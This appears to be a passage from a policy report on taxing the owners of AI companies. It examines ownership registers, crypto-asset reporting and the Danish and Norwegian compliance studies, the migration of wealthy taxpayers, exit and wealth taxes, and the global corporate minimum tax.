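The United States created a register of company owners and later removed almost everyone from it. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021 over President Trump's veto, required companies to report anyone who controlled them or owned at least 25% to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. The register was for officials, not the public. The law exempted 23 categories from the start, including listed companies, investment funds and large operating companies, so the register would have shown the owners of shell companies that hold shares in AI companies, but not the shareholders of the largest AI companies.

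Companies began reporting in January 2024, and lawsuits soon disrupted the programme. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies through an interim rule. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and promised to delete the information that Americans had already filed (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business*, 2026). Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, but they need to name only their non-American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.

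The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Corporate Transparency* (2026) that the exemption covers more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report. According to Bloomberg Law's *New Treasury Beneficial Ownership Rule Defangs Transparency Law* (2025), slightly under 12,000 companies a year report, instead of the 32 million first estimated.

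The Treasury defends the change as relief for legitimate small businesses. Nearly all the companies on the register were ordinary firms, and each had to file so that officials could find the few that were not. GAO objects that no other source provides the same information. Most states ask companies for the names of directors or managers, who may not be the owners. The Treasury's own 2026 risk assessment describes shell companies that laundered the proceeds of drug trafficking and fraud. GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to fill this information gap, and the Treasury disagreed.

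The register's record cannot settle this dispute, because officials hardly used it. GAO found that searches by the six federal agencies in the pilot phase fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low, and three of them left. FinCEN blamed the lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption.

American banks must still identify a company's owners when it opens its first account with them. But since February 2026 they have not had to repeat the check for each later account unless they have reason to doubt the information they hold. Ownership information is therefore spread across thousands of banks, and a foreign tax official can no longer expect a federal database to show who owns a Delaware company.

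A court may overturn the Treasury's beneficial ownership reporting rule. GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) found that the Treasury put the rule into force on 14 August 2026 without the 60-day delay that the law requires for major rules. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn it, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They also want to stop the Treasury from deleting the millions of reports that companies have already filed. If the Treasury deletes them before a court rules, a victory for the states would restore the duty to report but not the deleted reports.

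### Whether registers bring in tax

None of the studies cited here links an ownership register to higher tax revenue. Collin and colleagues measured purchases and the stock of property. Companies House's *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026) reports that the register's data have given HMRC more opportunities to identify possible non-compliance, but it gives no figure for additional tax collected.

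A fall in purchases may not raise revenue, because a buyer who avoids London may buy a flat in Dubai instead. Britain can also collect some property taxes without knowing who ultimately owns the property. For example, it can charge stamp duty to a company that buys a house, because the company must pay before it can become the registered owner.

The owner's name matters more for taxes that depend on a person's total wealth, which are the ones that redistribute most. Suppose a government taxed wealth above £10 million at 2% a year. Someone who owned five London flats worth £4 million each would owe £200,000. If five separate companies held the flats and officials could not connect them to the same person, they would see five owners below the threshold and collect nothing.

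HMRC already has the data to measure whether the register helps. It could take British residents whom the register first linked to a property in 2022 or 2023 and compare their tax returns before and after with those of similar residents who had always owned property in their own names. The Danish and French researchers made similar comparisons using bank reports.

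## Crypto assets: transaction data and reporting rules

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) also largely missed crypto assets such as bitcoin, which exist as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that a network of computers maintains jointly. *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies* (Boas and Barake, 2024) notes that the crypto market grew from about $5 billion in 2014 to more than $4 trillion at its 2025 peak. At that peak, it was almost a third as large as estimated global offshore wealth.

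### Who has the keys

To move a bitcoin, a person needs its private key, a secret number that authorises the transfer. Many investors leave their keys with a centralised exchange, a company that works much like a stockbroker. It checks customers' identities, looks after their coins and exchanges them for ordinary money. Other investors keep their keys in a self-held wallet, on a phone or an offline device, and no company has a customer file for that wallet. The blockchain shows every transfer publicly, but it lists addresses rather than names.

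The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) missed crypto held on many exchanges and in self-held wallets. According to the OECD, the rules covered traditional financial assets and money in accounts at financial institutions, and many crypto exchanges did not count as financial institutions. A self-held wallet involves no institution that could report it.

Most trading goes through exchanges. Their share was about 80% in the Danish tax authority's 2021 survey and 86% in a global estimate for 2025. Investors who want to spend their gains usually have to move the money through a bank, which leaves a record.

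### What Danish exchange records revealed

On 14 January 2019, the Danish tax authority ordered the country's three crypto exchanges to hand over their customers' transactions for 2016–2018. A second order in 2022 covered 2019–2021. Boas and Barake (latest version August 2026) linked these records to tax returns. Officials could match only about half of the 28,334 customers to a taxpayer. Some of the others were companies, and almost all the unmatched individuals had given no date of birth.

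Boas and Barake could not calculate every investor's exact gain, because some had bought their coins elsewhere, so they counted sellers as non-compliant only if they declared neither a gain nor a loss. Danish law requires sellers to declare either, and crypto prices change so much that anyone who sells makes one or the other. An investor who declared a single krone counted as compliant, so the results are minimum figures for non-compliance. More than 90% of sellers were non-compliant in every year from 2017 to 2021.

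Compliance improved among the largest investors. Non-compliant investors made 80–90% of all sales by value until 2019 and 69% in 2021. Their share fell to 55% among the top 10% of sellers but stayed near 90% among everyone else.

Some of the others may have been confused rather than dishonest. Danish tax returns have no box for crypto, so investors have to enter gains in the same field as taxable scholarships and rental services. Denmark also taxes gains at up to 53% but gives relief of at most 26% on losses. An investor who gains DKK 100 on one coin and loses DKK 100 on another can therefore owe DKK 27 despite making no net gain.

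### More declared, and more activity abroad

To estimate the effect of the 2019 order, Boas and Barake compared 9,903 customers of Danish exchanges with 8,088 Danes who traded only on foreign exchanges, which did not have to report. They identified this comparison group from bank transfers to and from the foreign exchanges. Between 2017, a boom year, and 2020, declared gains fell by 56% in the comparison group and rose by about 48% among customers of Danish exchanges. The difference of 104 percentage points amounts to an extra DKK 10.6 million of declared gains (about $1.6 million).

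Boas and Barake estimate that this was 26.5% of all the gains these customers made in 2020. They assume that without the order, declared gains would have fallen to DKK 4.5 million, in line with the comparison group, and that this would have been 11.2% of true gains, the same share as in 2017. Total gains would then be DKK 40 million. The result is sensitive to the assumed share. If it were 15%, total gains would be about DKK 30 million and the effect would rise to 35%. On the published figures, customers still hid about 62% of their gains.

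Some investors also turned to foreign exchanges. Boas and Barake followed 835 people who had used both Danish and foreign exchanges before the order. After it, their likelihood of sending money to or receiving money from a foreign exchange in a given quarter rose by about 5 percentage points relative to Danes who had used only foreign exchanges. Before the order, about 15% of the 835 had been active on a Danish exchange in a typical quarter, so the increase equals about a third of that share.

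A third is the upper bound, because these 835 people already knew how to use foreign exchanges. If nobody else moved, the shift equals only 3.7% of earlier trading on Danish exchanges. The measure also counts people making transfers, not the value of their trades. Activity on foreign exchanges fell in both groups after the boom of 2017–2018, but it fell much less among the 835, which is the evidence of a shift. The timing fits a response to the order, because the groups diverged within two quarters of the announcement. A clear effect on declared gains did not appear until 2020.

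Boas and Barake estimate that Denmark lost DKK 419 million in tax revenue on crypto in 2021, equal to 1.4% of its tax revenue from financial assets. That is more than the estimated DKK 358 million a year from automatic exchange of bank data. However, they extrapolated from 2,401 customers of Danish exchanges to the 390,181 people who, according to a survey, traded crypto that year. People who still chose an exchange that reported them were probably more honest than the rest, so the true loss may be larger. The loss would be smaller in years when prices rise less.

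### Norway: small sums and cheap letters

Norwegians must declare their crypto holdings and their gains. *Crypto Tax Evasion* (Meling, Mogstad and Vestre, 2024) linked trading records to tax returns and surveys. It found that 88% of holders declared no crypto, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Even among customers of Norwegian exchanges that shared identifiable data with the tax authority, 80% declared none. Boas and Barake report that the May 2026 version of the study found that non-compliance remained high from 2018 to 2024.

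Data on customers therefore did little by themselves in Norway, perhaps partly because each case involves so little tax. Meling and colleagues estimate that the average non-compliant holder evaded between $200 and $1,087. They tested two inexpensive responses. Reminder letters to people who had declared crypto once and then stopped made them 25 percentage points more likely to declare, and the extra tax just about covered the cost. Audits by post, which ask for documents such as bank statements, paid off only if officials could identify likely evaders.

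Far more Norwegians declare crypto now than in 2019, when 6,470 did. Digital Watch's *Norway sees surge in cryptocurrency tax declarations* reports that declared holdings exceeded $4 billion in 2024. Non-compliance could still be widespread, because the number of holders also grew and the people who declare may own more than those who do not. Since January 2026, Norwegian exchanges have had to report on their customers regularly. The studies end before that change, so they cannot show whether regular reports work better than occasional requests for data.

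### How the new exchange of crypto data works

The Danish results suggest that one country's rules push some investors abroad. The OECD's response is the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), approved in 2022–2023, which extends the automatic exchange of tax information between countries to cover customers of crypto exchanges and brokers.

Suppose our Danish resident opens an account at an exchange in Jersey and buys bitcoin for €50,000. Later that year she sells half of it for €40,000 and moves the rest, then also worth €40,000, to her own wallet.

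Once a year the exchange reports on her to Denmark through Jersey's tax authority, as a bank would under the CRS. For each type of crypto asset, the report gives her total purchases, sales, swaps for other crypto assets, and transfers. Global Digital Finance's *CARF and CRS 2.0 Survival Skills for the Run Up to 2026* (2025), a guide from an industry body, lists transfers to and from self-held wallets among the reportable transactions. A company that processes crypto payments on a customer's behalf must also report, in a separate category, any single payment above $50,000 to a merchant.

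The Danish tax authority can now calculate the investor's gain. She sold half of her bitcoin for €40,000, and that half had cost her €25,000, so she owes tax on €15,000. This works only because she bought and sold on the same exchange. In the Danish data, 8.7% of investors had sold more crypto on the exchange than they had bought there, so their gains could not be calculated from its records.

A CARF report shows purchases but, unlike a bank's report under the CRS, no year-end balance, so it is more useful for a tax on gains than for a wealth tax. If a Danish resident moves €40,000 in crypto to her own wallet, Danish officials learn about the transfer but not what she does with the coins afterwards. If they obtain the wallet's address, they can follow later transfers on the blockchain, at least until the coins reach an address whose owner they cannot identify.

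The CARF is stricter than the CRS about finding the owners of companies. Under the CRS, a bank can often rely on a professionally managed investment company to report its own owners, the gap that mattered most in the leaked Isle of Man records. According to the OECD's FAQ *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025), a crypto exchange cannot treat such a company as exempt and has to look for the owners itself unless the company counts as active.

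Under the same document, an exchange has to report only if it has a link to a participating country, such as a branch. Having customers there is not enough, so an exchange based entirely outside the participating countries can serve Danes without reporting on them under the CARF.

### Which countries have joined

The OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2025) lists 52 jurisdictions that planned to start exchanging data in 2027, including most EU countries, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Cayman Islands. Another 17 planned to start in 2028, including Hong Kong, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Regfollower later counted 76 committed members, some with a 2029 start date.

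Some dates have already slipped. Switzerland was in the 2027 group, but a parliamentary committee suspended work on the Swiss list of partner countries in November 2025, and the Federal Department of Finance then announced that the crypto rules would not apply in 2026. The government approved 57 partners on 25 November 2026, with exchanges from 2028, according to Faridi (2026) in *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*. It had proposed 74 the year before, and even that list left out the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, according to Keystone-SDA's *Cryptocurrencies Confederation publishes list of countries for crypto exchange* (2025).

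Hong Kong passed its CARF crypto tax reporting law on 4 November 2026, according to *香港立法會通過CARF加密資產稅務申報法案* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 品傳媒. Exchanges there will collect data from January 2027, and the tax authority will send the first reports in 2028. Australia had not yet committed as of the OECD's 2025 list, but it published draft legislation in October 2026. The Australian Treasury's *Crypto asset tax transparency* (2026) describes a bill that would also make providers report transactions by Australian residents, so officials would receive domestic and foreign data together.

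Several of the largest financial centres will thus start at least a year after most of Europe. Depositors moved money between havens when countries adopted the CRS in stages. Crypto investors can move their assets more easily, by opening an account online at a foreign crypto exchange and sending their coins to it directly.

### The American position

The United States has committed to exchanging data under the CARF in 2028, so its crypto companies would need to start collecting it in 2027. In April 2026 the OECD was still waiting for the US Treasury's regulations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Business Input on US Treasury Crypto Rules to Inform OECD Tweaks* (2026). Until those regulations take effect, the CARF does not require American crypto exchanges to identify French or Brazilian customers for those customers' tax authorities.

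US brokers have begun to report their customers' digital asset sales to the US tax authority. In *Crypto users want to comply but knowledge gaps persist, survey finds*, Shaw describes an autumn 2025 survey of 3,000 American crypto users, 65% of whom said they had reported crypto on a tax return. In Norway, fewer than one in eight holders declared any. Americans may be more compliant, but people also overstate their honesty in surveys, and this one was commissioned by a crypto exchange and a seller of crypto tax software.

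On 5 October 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury unit that had ended ownership reporting for American companies, withdrew two proposed rules on virtual currency. MLex's *Proposed virtual currency reporting rules withdrawn by US FinCEN* quotes the agency as saying the withdrawal was part of the administration's "deregulatory agenda". The proposals concerned money laundering, so withdrawing them does not cancel the American commitment to the CARF, but it makes a late or narrow American version more likely.

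### Trading without a company in the middle

Some investors trade on decentralised exchanges, where software matches buyers and sellers and no company holds their coins. The CARF can cover such a platform if a person or company has enough control or influence over it to collect the data. The OECD allows countries to postpone this test for decentralised finance until it issues more guidance, and the many platforms that nobody clearly controls may never meet the test.

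Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis, including to governments, estimated that six large blockchains had $457 billion of taxable activity in 2025 and that the CARF covered only 14% of it, according to The Block's *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025* (2026). The rest was trading on decentralised exchanges, transfers between individuals, payments, and income such as lending interest.

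The 14% understates the CARF's share of all crypto activity because Chainalysis left out trading inside centralised exchanges, which the exchanges record in their own books rather than on a blockchain. That trading makes up most of the market, and the CARF covers it. The $457 billion also includes payments, although someone who pays with crypto usually owes tax only on any gain since buying it. Chainalysis has a commercial interest in a large figure, since governments worried about blockchain activity are potential customers. Its estimate still suggests that the CARF misses most activity outside centralised exchanges.

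### Few large fortunes in the data

Customers of Danish exchanges held about $2,100 in crypto on average in 2016–2018, roughly a tenth of their financial assets. Non-compliance was close to 90% in every wealth group, from the poorest tenth to the richest. Wealth in tax havens, by contrast, is concentrated among the richest households. Better enforcement on crypto would raise some revenue, but this evidence suggests much of it would come from people of ordinary means.

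The top 10% of sellers by sales accounted for 55% of the lost tax. In 2017 they sold about DKK 193,000 (roughly $30,000) each on average, which is a substantial amount but not a great fortune.

The data may miss the rich. They cover three small exchanges under Danish supervision, and wealthy people who wanted to hide assets had good reason to hold them elsewhere. Someone with $10 million in a self-held wallet would not appear in the records. Boas and Barake also capped extreme values, so the averages understate the largest holdings. Their study shows that small investors evade tax on crypto, but it does not rule out evasion by large investors.

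Owners of AI companies have less reason to hide wealth in crypto. A founder whose fortune consists of company shares would have to sell some of them to buy bitcoin, and the sale would normally leave a record and, in most countries, create a tax bill. The greater risk is that the shares themselves are turned into crypto tokens.

### Shares in the form of tokens

A tokenised share is a blockchain entry that represents a company share or a claim on one. *Tokenized Assets Can Fall Outside Crypto Reporting, OECD Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) refers to assets that fall under the CRS instead. The OECD's test is whether holders can transfer the token without a traditional intermediary. If the law allows only banks and other custodians to hold and transfer it, the CRS applies, as it does to an ordinary share. The CRS also covers tokenised shares in a regulated fund that controls its own register.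 A token that people can freely transfer to one another counts as a crypto asset.

The table applies the test to a Danish resident who owns shares in an AI company.

| How she holds the shares | Rules that apply | What Denmark learns each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares at a foreign bank | CRS | Their value at the end of the year, dividends and sale proceeds |
| Tokens that only custodians may hold | CRS | The same |
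| Freely transferable tokens at a foreign crypto exchange | CARF, and also the CRS if the exchange counts as a financial institution | Total purchases, sales and transfers; the year-end value only if the CRS applies |
| The same tokens in her own wallet | Neither | At most, that she moved them out of an exchange |

The arrangement in the second row suits a wealth tax better than the one in the third, because the CRS provides a balance. Governments could therefore protect the tax base by requiring investors to hold tokenised shares through custodians, but this would sacrifice the direct trading that attracts some investors to tokens.

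The last row would become a serious problem if investors came to hold much of the world's AI capital in their own wallets. Governments could require the company that issues the tokens to report who holds them, since it has to know where to send dividends. But many fast-growing companies pay no dividends and could go for years without learning their shareholders' names.

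## Migration studies and competition between jurisdictions

Bank reports, ownership registers and crypto reports give a government information about its own residents, so an owner can lawfully leave the system by becoming resident in another country. Suppose the founder of an AI company lives in a country that taxes gains at 25% when the owner sells, and her shares have risen from €10 million to €100 million. If she sells while she lives there, she owes €22.5 million. If she first moves to the United Arab Emirates, which does not tax personal income, she may owe nothing to either country, even though her bank correctly reports the sale to the Emirates.

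The United States is the main exception, because it taxes its citizens wherever they live. FATCA reports cover them even in Dubai. An American founder could escape federal tax only by giving up citizenship, and US law taxes most wealthy people who do so as if they had sold all their assets the day before. The founder could still escape a state tax by moving from California to Nevada.

### Passports that misdirect a bank's report

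A tax evader can get some of the benefits of moving without leaving home. Banks rely largely on customers' own declarations of tax residence, and a purchased passport can make a false declaration look credible. The EU Tax Observatory's *The new luxury freeports* gives the example of a German resident who donates $100,000 to a government agency in Dominica, receives a passport without ever living there, and uses it to open a Swiss account. If he declares that he lives in Dominica, Switzerland reports the account to Dominica instead of Germany. He still owes German tax because he still lives in Germany, so this is evasion rather than a lawful move.

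Langenmayr and Zyska (2021), in *Escaping the Exchange of Information*, used data on cross-border bank deposits to look for signs that tax evaders buy citizenship to avoid automatic exchange of bank information. They found that deposits in tax havens rise after a country begins to sell citizenship. This evidence is indirect because the data cover countries rather than individuals. Some buyers may really have moved, and others may have wanted the passport for travel. Many sellers are also small island states, where a few large accounts can change the total. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*, Ahrens, Hakelberg and Rixen found only limited evidence that evaders use such passports, or shell companies, to get around automatic exchange.

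Banks could prevent much of this by asking more questions. In 2018 the OECD published a list of high-risk programmes and asked banks to find out where else customers who use them have residence rights and where they file their tax returns. An article on the blog Austaxpolicy about Langenmayr and Zyska's paper suggests that countries that sell citizenship could also inform the buyer's country of origin, or mark the passports so that bank clerks can recognise them.

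### Sweden and Denmark: few of the wealthy left

A real change of residence is much harder to prevent, so its effect on tax revenue depends on how many owners move. The most detailed evidence comes from Scandinavia. Until 2007 Sweden charged 1.5% a year on household wealth above a threshold, and its decision to abolish the tax was unexpected. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) compared households exposed to the tax, mainly the richest 2%, with others. It found that wealthy Swedes became 30% less likely to emigrate after the repeal.

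Few wealthy Swedes emigrated in any year, so even a large percentage change in emigration involved few people. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. Danish reforms in the 1980s and 1990s produced a similar response.

When entrepreneurs left Sweden, employment in their businesses fell by 33% and value added by 34%, mostly because firms closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45% of the closed firms, and the employees lost little income. Across the whole economy, a one-point tax rise reduces employment by only 0.02% and value added by 0.10%.

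Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that migration costs the government 22 cents of each extra dollar that a wealth tax raises. Changes in the behaviour of people who stay, including lower saving, avoidance and evasion, cost another 54 cents. If the two losses simply add up, the government keeps 24 cents. Bank reports can reduce the loss from evasion but not the loss from migration. The 54-cent estimate is based on Danish reforms made long before the automatic exchange of bank information, so the loss from evasion may already be smaller.

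The Swedish tax was unusually light for founders. It exempted unlisted shares and private businesses in which the owner held more than 25%, and the average rate at the top of the distribution was only about 0.5%. The founder of a private AI company would have had little reason to leave Sweden to avoid it.

### Norway: a much stronger response

Norway taxes private business wealth. In November 2021 a new government announced that it would raise the top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and the dividend tax rate from about 32% to 35%. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, compared households worth more than NOK 100 million (about $10 million) with households worth NOK 15–25 million, whose average wealth tax rate barely changed. About 0.2% of the richer group left Norway each year before the reform. In 2022 more than 2% left, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

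Relative to the size of the tax change, this response is about 60 times the Swedish one. Blandhol offers several explanations besides the taxation of private businesses. Owners can now run a company from abroad much more easily than in the 1990s. Until 29 November 2022, Norwegian law also let them leave with unrealised gains, return after five years and sell tax-free, and some may have hurried to leave because they guessed that the government would end this. The calculation leaves out dividend tax, which owners can also escape by emigrating. Blandhol therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound on the long-run response.

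Households that left in 2022 had paid about 2.3% of the previous year's wealth tax, whereas earlier leavers had paid less than 1%. Whether the tax rise loses money depends on how long such departures continue. Blandhol's model puts the direct gain from the higher rates at 23% of wealth tax revenue. If households paying 2.3% of the revenue left every year and no new fortunes replaced theirs, departures would cancel that gain in about nine years. If 2022 was a one-time rush, the tax rise would increase Norway's revenue. The model assumes a lasting response and predicts that wealth tax revenue eventually falls by more than 80%, but the data end in 2022, which is too early to confirm this.

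Other countries' rules affected the choice of destination. Norway normally continues to tax emigrants for up to three years, but its treaty with Switzerland ends their tax liability on the first day.

### Britain: the first tax returns are still to come

Until April 2025, British residents whose legal permanent home was abroad, known as non-doms, could choose to pay no British tax on foreign income and gains that they kept abroad. The government replaced this with a four-year exemption for newcomers and extended inheritance tax to long-term residents' worldwide assets.

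Much of the reporting on the "exodus" covers the period before the tax reform took effect. In the old regime's final year, the number of people claiming non-dom status fell 1% to 81,900, and the tax they paid rose 9% to £13.6 billion, according to Young (2026), in *Non-dom tax take rose 9% to £13.6bn as numbers fell, HMRC says*. Press accounts from the same week give different figures. The Spectator's *Are the rich still fleeing Britain?* (2026) reports a fall of about 400, while Carey (2026), in *More than 1,000 non-doms left UK before tax reform took effect*, counts more than a thousand departures. Newcomers may have replaced some of those who left, which would explain part of the difference.

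Early payroll data for 2025 matched the official forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Preliminary UK Tax Data Eases Worries of Non-Dom Exodus, FT Says* (2025). But that forecast already assumed that one in four non-doms with trusts would leave. Payroll records also miss people who live on investment income, the group a tax on capital most needs to reach.

Higher estimates also have weaknesses. WealthBriefing's *At Least 10 Per Cent Of UK Non-Doms Have Left* (2025) describes a study that uses figures from Henley & Partners, a firm that advises wealthy people on migration. Those figures cover London's millionaires in 2024, not non-doms. The £120 billion in Carey's *UK loses £120bn as super-wealthy flee* (2026) must refer to fortunes rather than lost tax, since non-doms paid only £13.6 billion in tax in total. The steel magnate Lakshmi Mittal, worth more than £30 billion, would account for a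 quarter of the £120 billion.

According to Blandhol's summary, Advani, Burgherr and Summers found that an earlier British tax rise on wealthy foreigners modestly increased departures. The 2025 reform went further, but reliable figures on its effects are not yet available because taxpayers have until 31 January 2027 to file returns for its first year.

### Exit taxes

An exit tax treats a person who leaves as if she had sold her assets on the day of departure. The AI founder who moves to the Emirates would owe her old country €22.5 million on her €90 million gain, even if she never sold. This removes the tax advantage of leaving just before a sale. It does not apply to gains that arise after she leaves, or replace the wealth and dividend taxes she would have paid in later years.

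Collecting an exit tax is difficult because a founder with unlisted shares may have no cash, and officials must value a company that nobody has recently traded. Governments therefore often let people postpone payment. Norway closed its five-year loophole in 2022 but still let emigrants defer the tax indefinitely until it set a 12-year limit in 2024. Sweden has no formal exit tax but claims the right to tax gains that former residents make within ten years of leaving.

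Deferral creates an information problem that automatic exchange does not solve. Once the founder is resident in the Emirates, her bank reports the sale to the Emirates rather than to her old country, which must request the records or require a guarantee before she leaves. The United States avoids this problem because FATCA requires foreign banks to report on US citizens wherever they live.

Good evidence on whether exit taxes keep people at home is scarce. Blandhol simulates a tax of 1% of a company's market value and finds that it barely protects revenue from the Norwegian tax rise, with the long-run loss shrinking only from 88% to 85%. However, output falls by 1.3% without the exit tax and rises by 0.2% with it, because more of the most productive owners stay. A 1% tax is very small. The AI founder would pay €1 million instead of €22.5 million, so the simulation is weak evidence on exit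 taxes at the rates that governments usually charge on gains.

### France: a vote on a minimum tax

In February 2025 the French National Assembly passed a bill, by 116 votes to 39, that would have made people with more than €100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. It was a national version of the worldwide minimum tax that Gabriel Zucman had proposed to the G20. It would have applied to about 1,800 households, and Zucman expected it to raise about €20 billion a year. To discourage departures, the bill would have kept people liable for five years after they left France.

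The Senate rejected the bill in June. On 31 October 2025 the Assembly itself voted down the same idea as a budget amendment, by 228 votes to 172. Part of the argument concerned the founders of Mistral, a French AI company, who were each worth more than €1 billion on paper but held unlisted shares that paid no dividends. One of them said he could not pay the tax, and Zucman replied that owners without cash could pay in shares.

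### California: a tax that reached the ballot

California's proposal got further, reaching the ballot as Proposition 40. It would have charged a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' worldwide wealth, payable over five years. The tax would have applied to billionaires resident in the state on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so that nobody could avoid it by leaving during the campaign.

California voters rejected the proposed billionaire tax by 52.8% to 47.2% on 3 November 2026, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo the ban, according to *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026). The health workers' union behind the tax intends to try again in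 2028.

About two-thirds of Californian billionaires' wealth consists of large stakes in listed companies, which the law already makes them disclose, so lack of information about the owners was not the main obstacle to the California Billionaire Tax Act. Opponents argued that billionaires would leave and take their income tax with them, and economists disagreed sharply about how much that would cost the state. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, expected the state to gain about $100 billion. Saez had been an unpaid adviser to the campaign for the tax. Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, expected the state to lose money.

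| | Boll and colleagues | Jaros and Rauh |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires who left before 2026 | Few, if any, could have met the residence test in time | Their departure removed 28.6% of the taxable wealth |
| Revenue from the tax | About $104 billion | About $30 billion |
| State income tax that billionaires pay each year | $3.2 billion | $3.3–5.8 billion |
| How long departures last | They fade if no further tax follows | Permanently |
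| Net effect on the state | A large gain | A loss of $38.9 billion |

Departures explain less of the revenue gap than the public argument suggested. Jaros and Rauh also exclude about $255 billion of wealth belonging to people who had moved before 2025. After both corrections, a 5% tax would still raise roughly $69 billion. Much of the remaining drop to $30 billion comes from their judgement that courts might strike down or narrow the tax.

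Only six of 214 billionaires had reportedly left before the cut-off date, according to Fortune (2026), but they would have owed $27 billion. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold almost a quarter of all Californian billionaire wealth. Boll and colleagues doubt that such moves would have succeeded legally, because the campaign filed the final text only five weeks before that date and California requires people to cut most of their personal and business ties. Tax officials and courts would have had to settle the question, but because of the vote they never will.

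The net effect on California's revenue depends mostly on how long the movers would stay away. Jaros and Rauh's figures imply that the lost income tax has a present value of about $69 billion. Boll and colleagues point out that an earlier calculation by Rauh and co-authors valued a permanent loss at 67 times one year's tax. At that multiple, $69 billion corresponds to about $1 billion a year. If the movers stayed away for only ten years, the loss would be worth less than $10 billion, and a tax that raised only $30 billion would still leave California about $20 billion better off.

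People respond to expected taxes as well as actual ones, so it is not unreasonable to assume a permanent loss. A billionaire who believed that a "one-time" tax would return every few years would have a lasting reason to live in Nevada. Proposition 42 makes another tax less likely, so if fear of further taxes drove the departures, some of the movers should now come back.

Evidence from state taxes on inheritance suggests that very rich Americans move between states to avoid tax. Moretti and Wilson found that such taxes reduce the number of the 400 richest Americans who die in a state by 35%. Using this result, Boll and colleagues calculate that a 5% wealth tax announced well in advance could shrink the tax base by about 21%, which is why the initiative set an early cut-off date. A government cannot rely on surprise to prevent departures under an annual tax, but Boll and colleagues estimate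 that such a tax would still raise substantial revenue after people leave.

Brin bought a $42 million house on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe and gave more than $100 million to the campaign against the tax, according to *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (Croucher, 2026). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed it. On the same day, Californians voted to make higher income tax rates for top earners permanent, so they did not object to taxing the rich in general. But an income tax does not reach unrealised gains, which make up at least 80% of these fortunes.

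### The minimum tax on companies

A government can also tax AI capital through the company, before the profits reach the owner. This tax does not change just because an owner moves abroad. California, for instance, taxes corporations according to the share of their US sales they make in the state, wherever their shareholders live. But companies can shift profits between countries, and this may be particularly easy for AI companies, because a subsidiary almost anywhere can own the rights to a model.

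In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed through the OECD to limit this competition with a 15% minimum tax on corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. A group calculates its effective tax rate separately for each country. If the rate in a country is below 15%, that country can collect the difference. If it does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

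The minimum tax does not apply to all profit, because a group can exclude a return on its payroll and physical assets in each country. The excluded return will be 5% of their value from 2033 and is higher until then. Suppose a European AI group earns €1 billion in a country with no corporate tax. If the profit comes from licensing a model and the group has no staff or equipment there, the group owes €150 million. If the profit comes from a data centre worth €8 billion, the group can exclude €400 million at the 5% rate and owes €90 million, or 9% of its profit. Governments can therefore still use low taxes to attract data centres and chips, and they can also compete with cheap land, electricity and direct subsidies.

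American groups have a separate arrangement. The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies' profits and threatened retaliatory taxes, but dropped the threat after a deal with the other G7 countries in June 2025. In January 2026 the wider group of countries working through the OECD agreed not to collect the difference on profits that an American group earns in the United States or in third countries. A low-tax country can still collect the minimum on profits the group earns there.

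The United States instead applies its own minimum tax of about 12.6–14% to foreign profits, but calculates the rate on the worldwide total, so an American AI company can offset lightly taxed profits in one country with heavily taxed profits in another. A European competitor cannot. Other countries also can no longer respond if the US government gives its AI companies generous tax credits at home. Since most of the largest AI companies are American, this arrangement exempts much of the AI industry from the strongest part of the agreement. The January package also lets all groups keep more of the tax breaks that governments tie to spending or production, up to a limit that rises with payroll and physical assets.

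### Talks on a UN convention

Many developing countries think the OECD's tax rules favour rich countries too much and have taken the issue to the United Nations. Member states are negotiating a framework convention on tax cooperation and two protocols, one on cross-border services, including digital ones, and one on disputes. The negotiating committee has three years and nine sessions, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). Its mandate includes the effective taxation of very wealthy individuals as well as companies.

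The services protocol matters most for AI profits. Under most current treaties, Kenya can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. An AI company can therefore sell subscriptions to thousands of Kenyans from servers in another country and owe no Kenyan profit tax. If the customer's country could impose a source-based tax on these payments, the company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters or the rights to its models.

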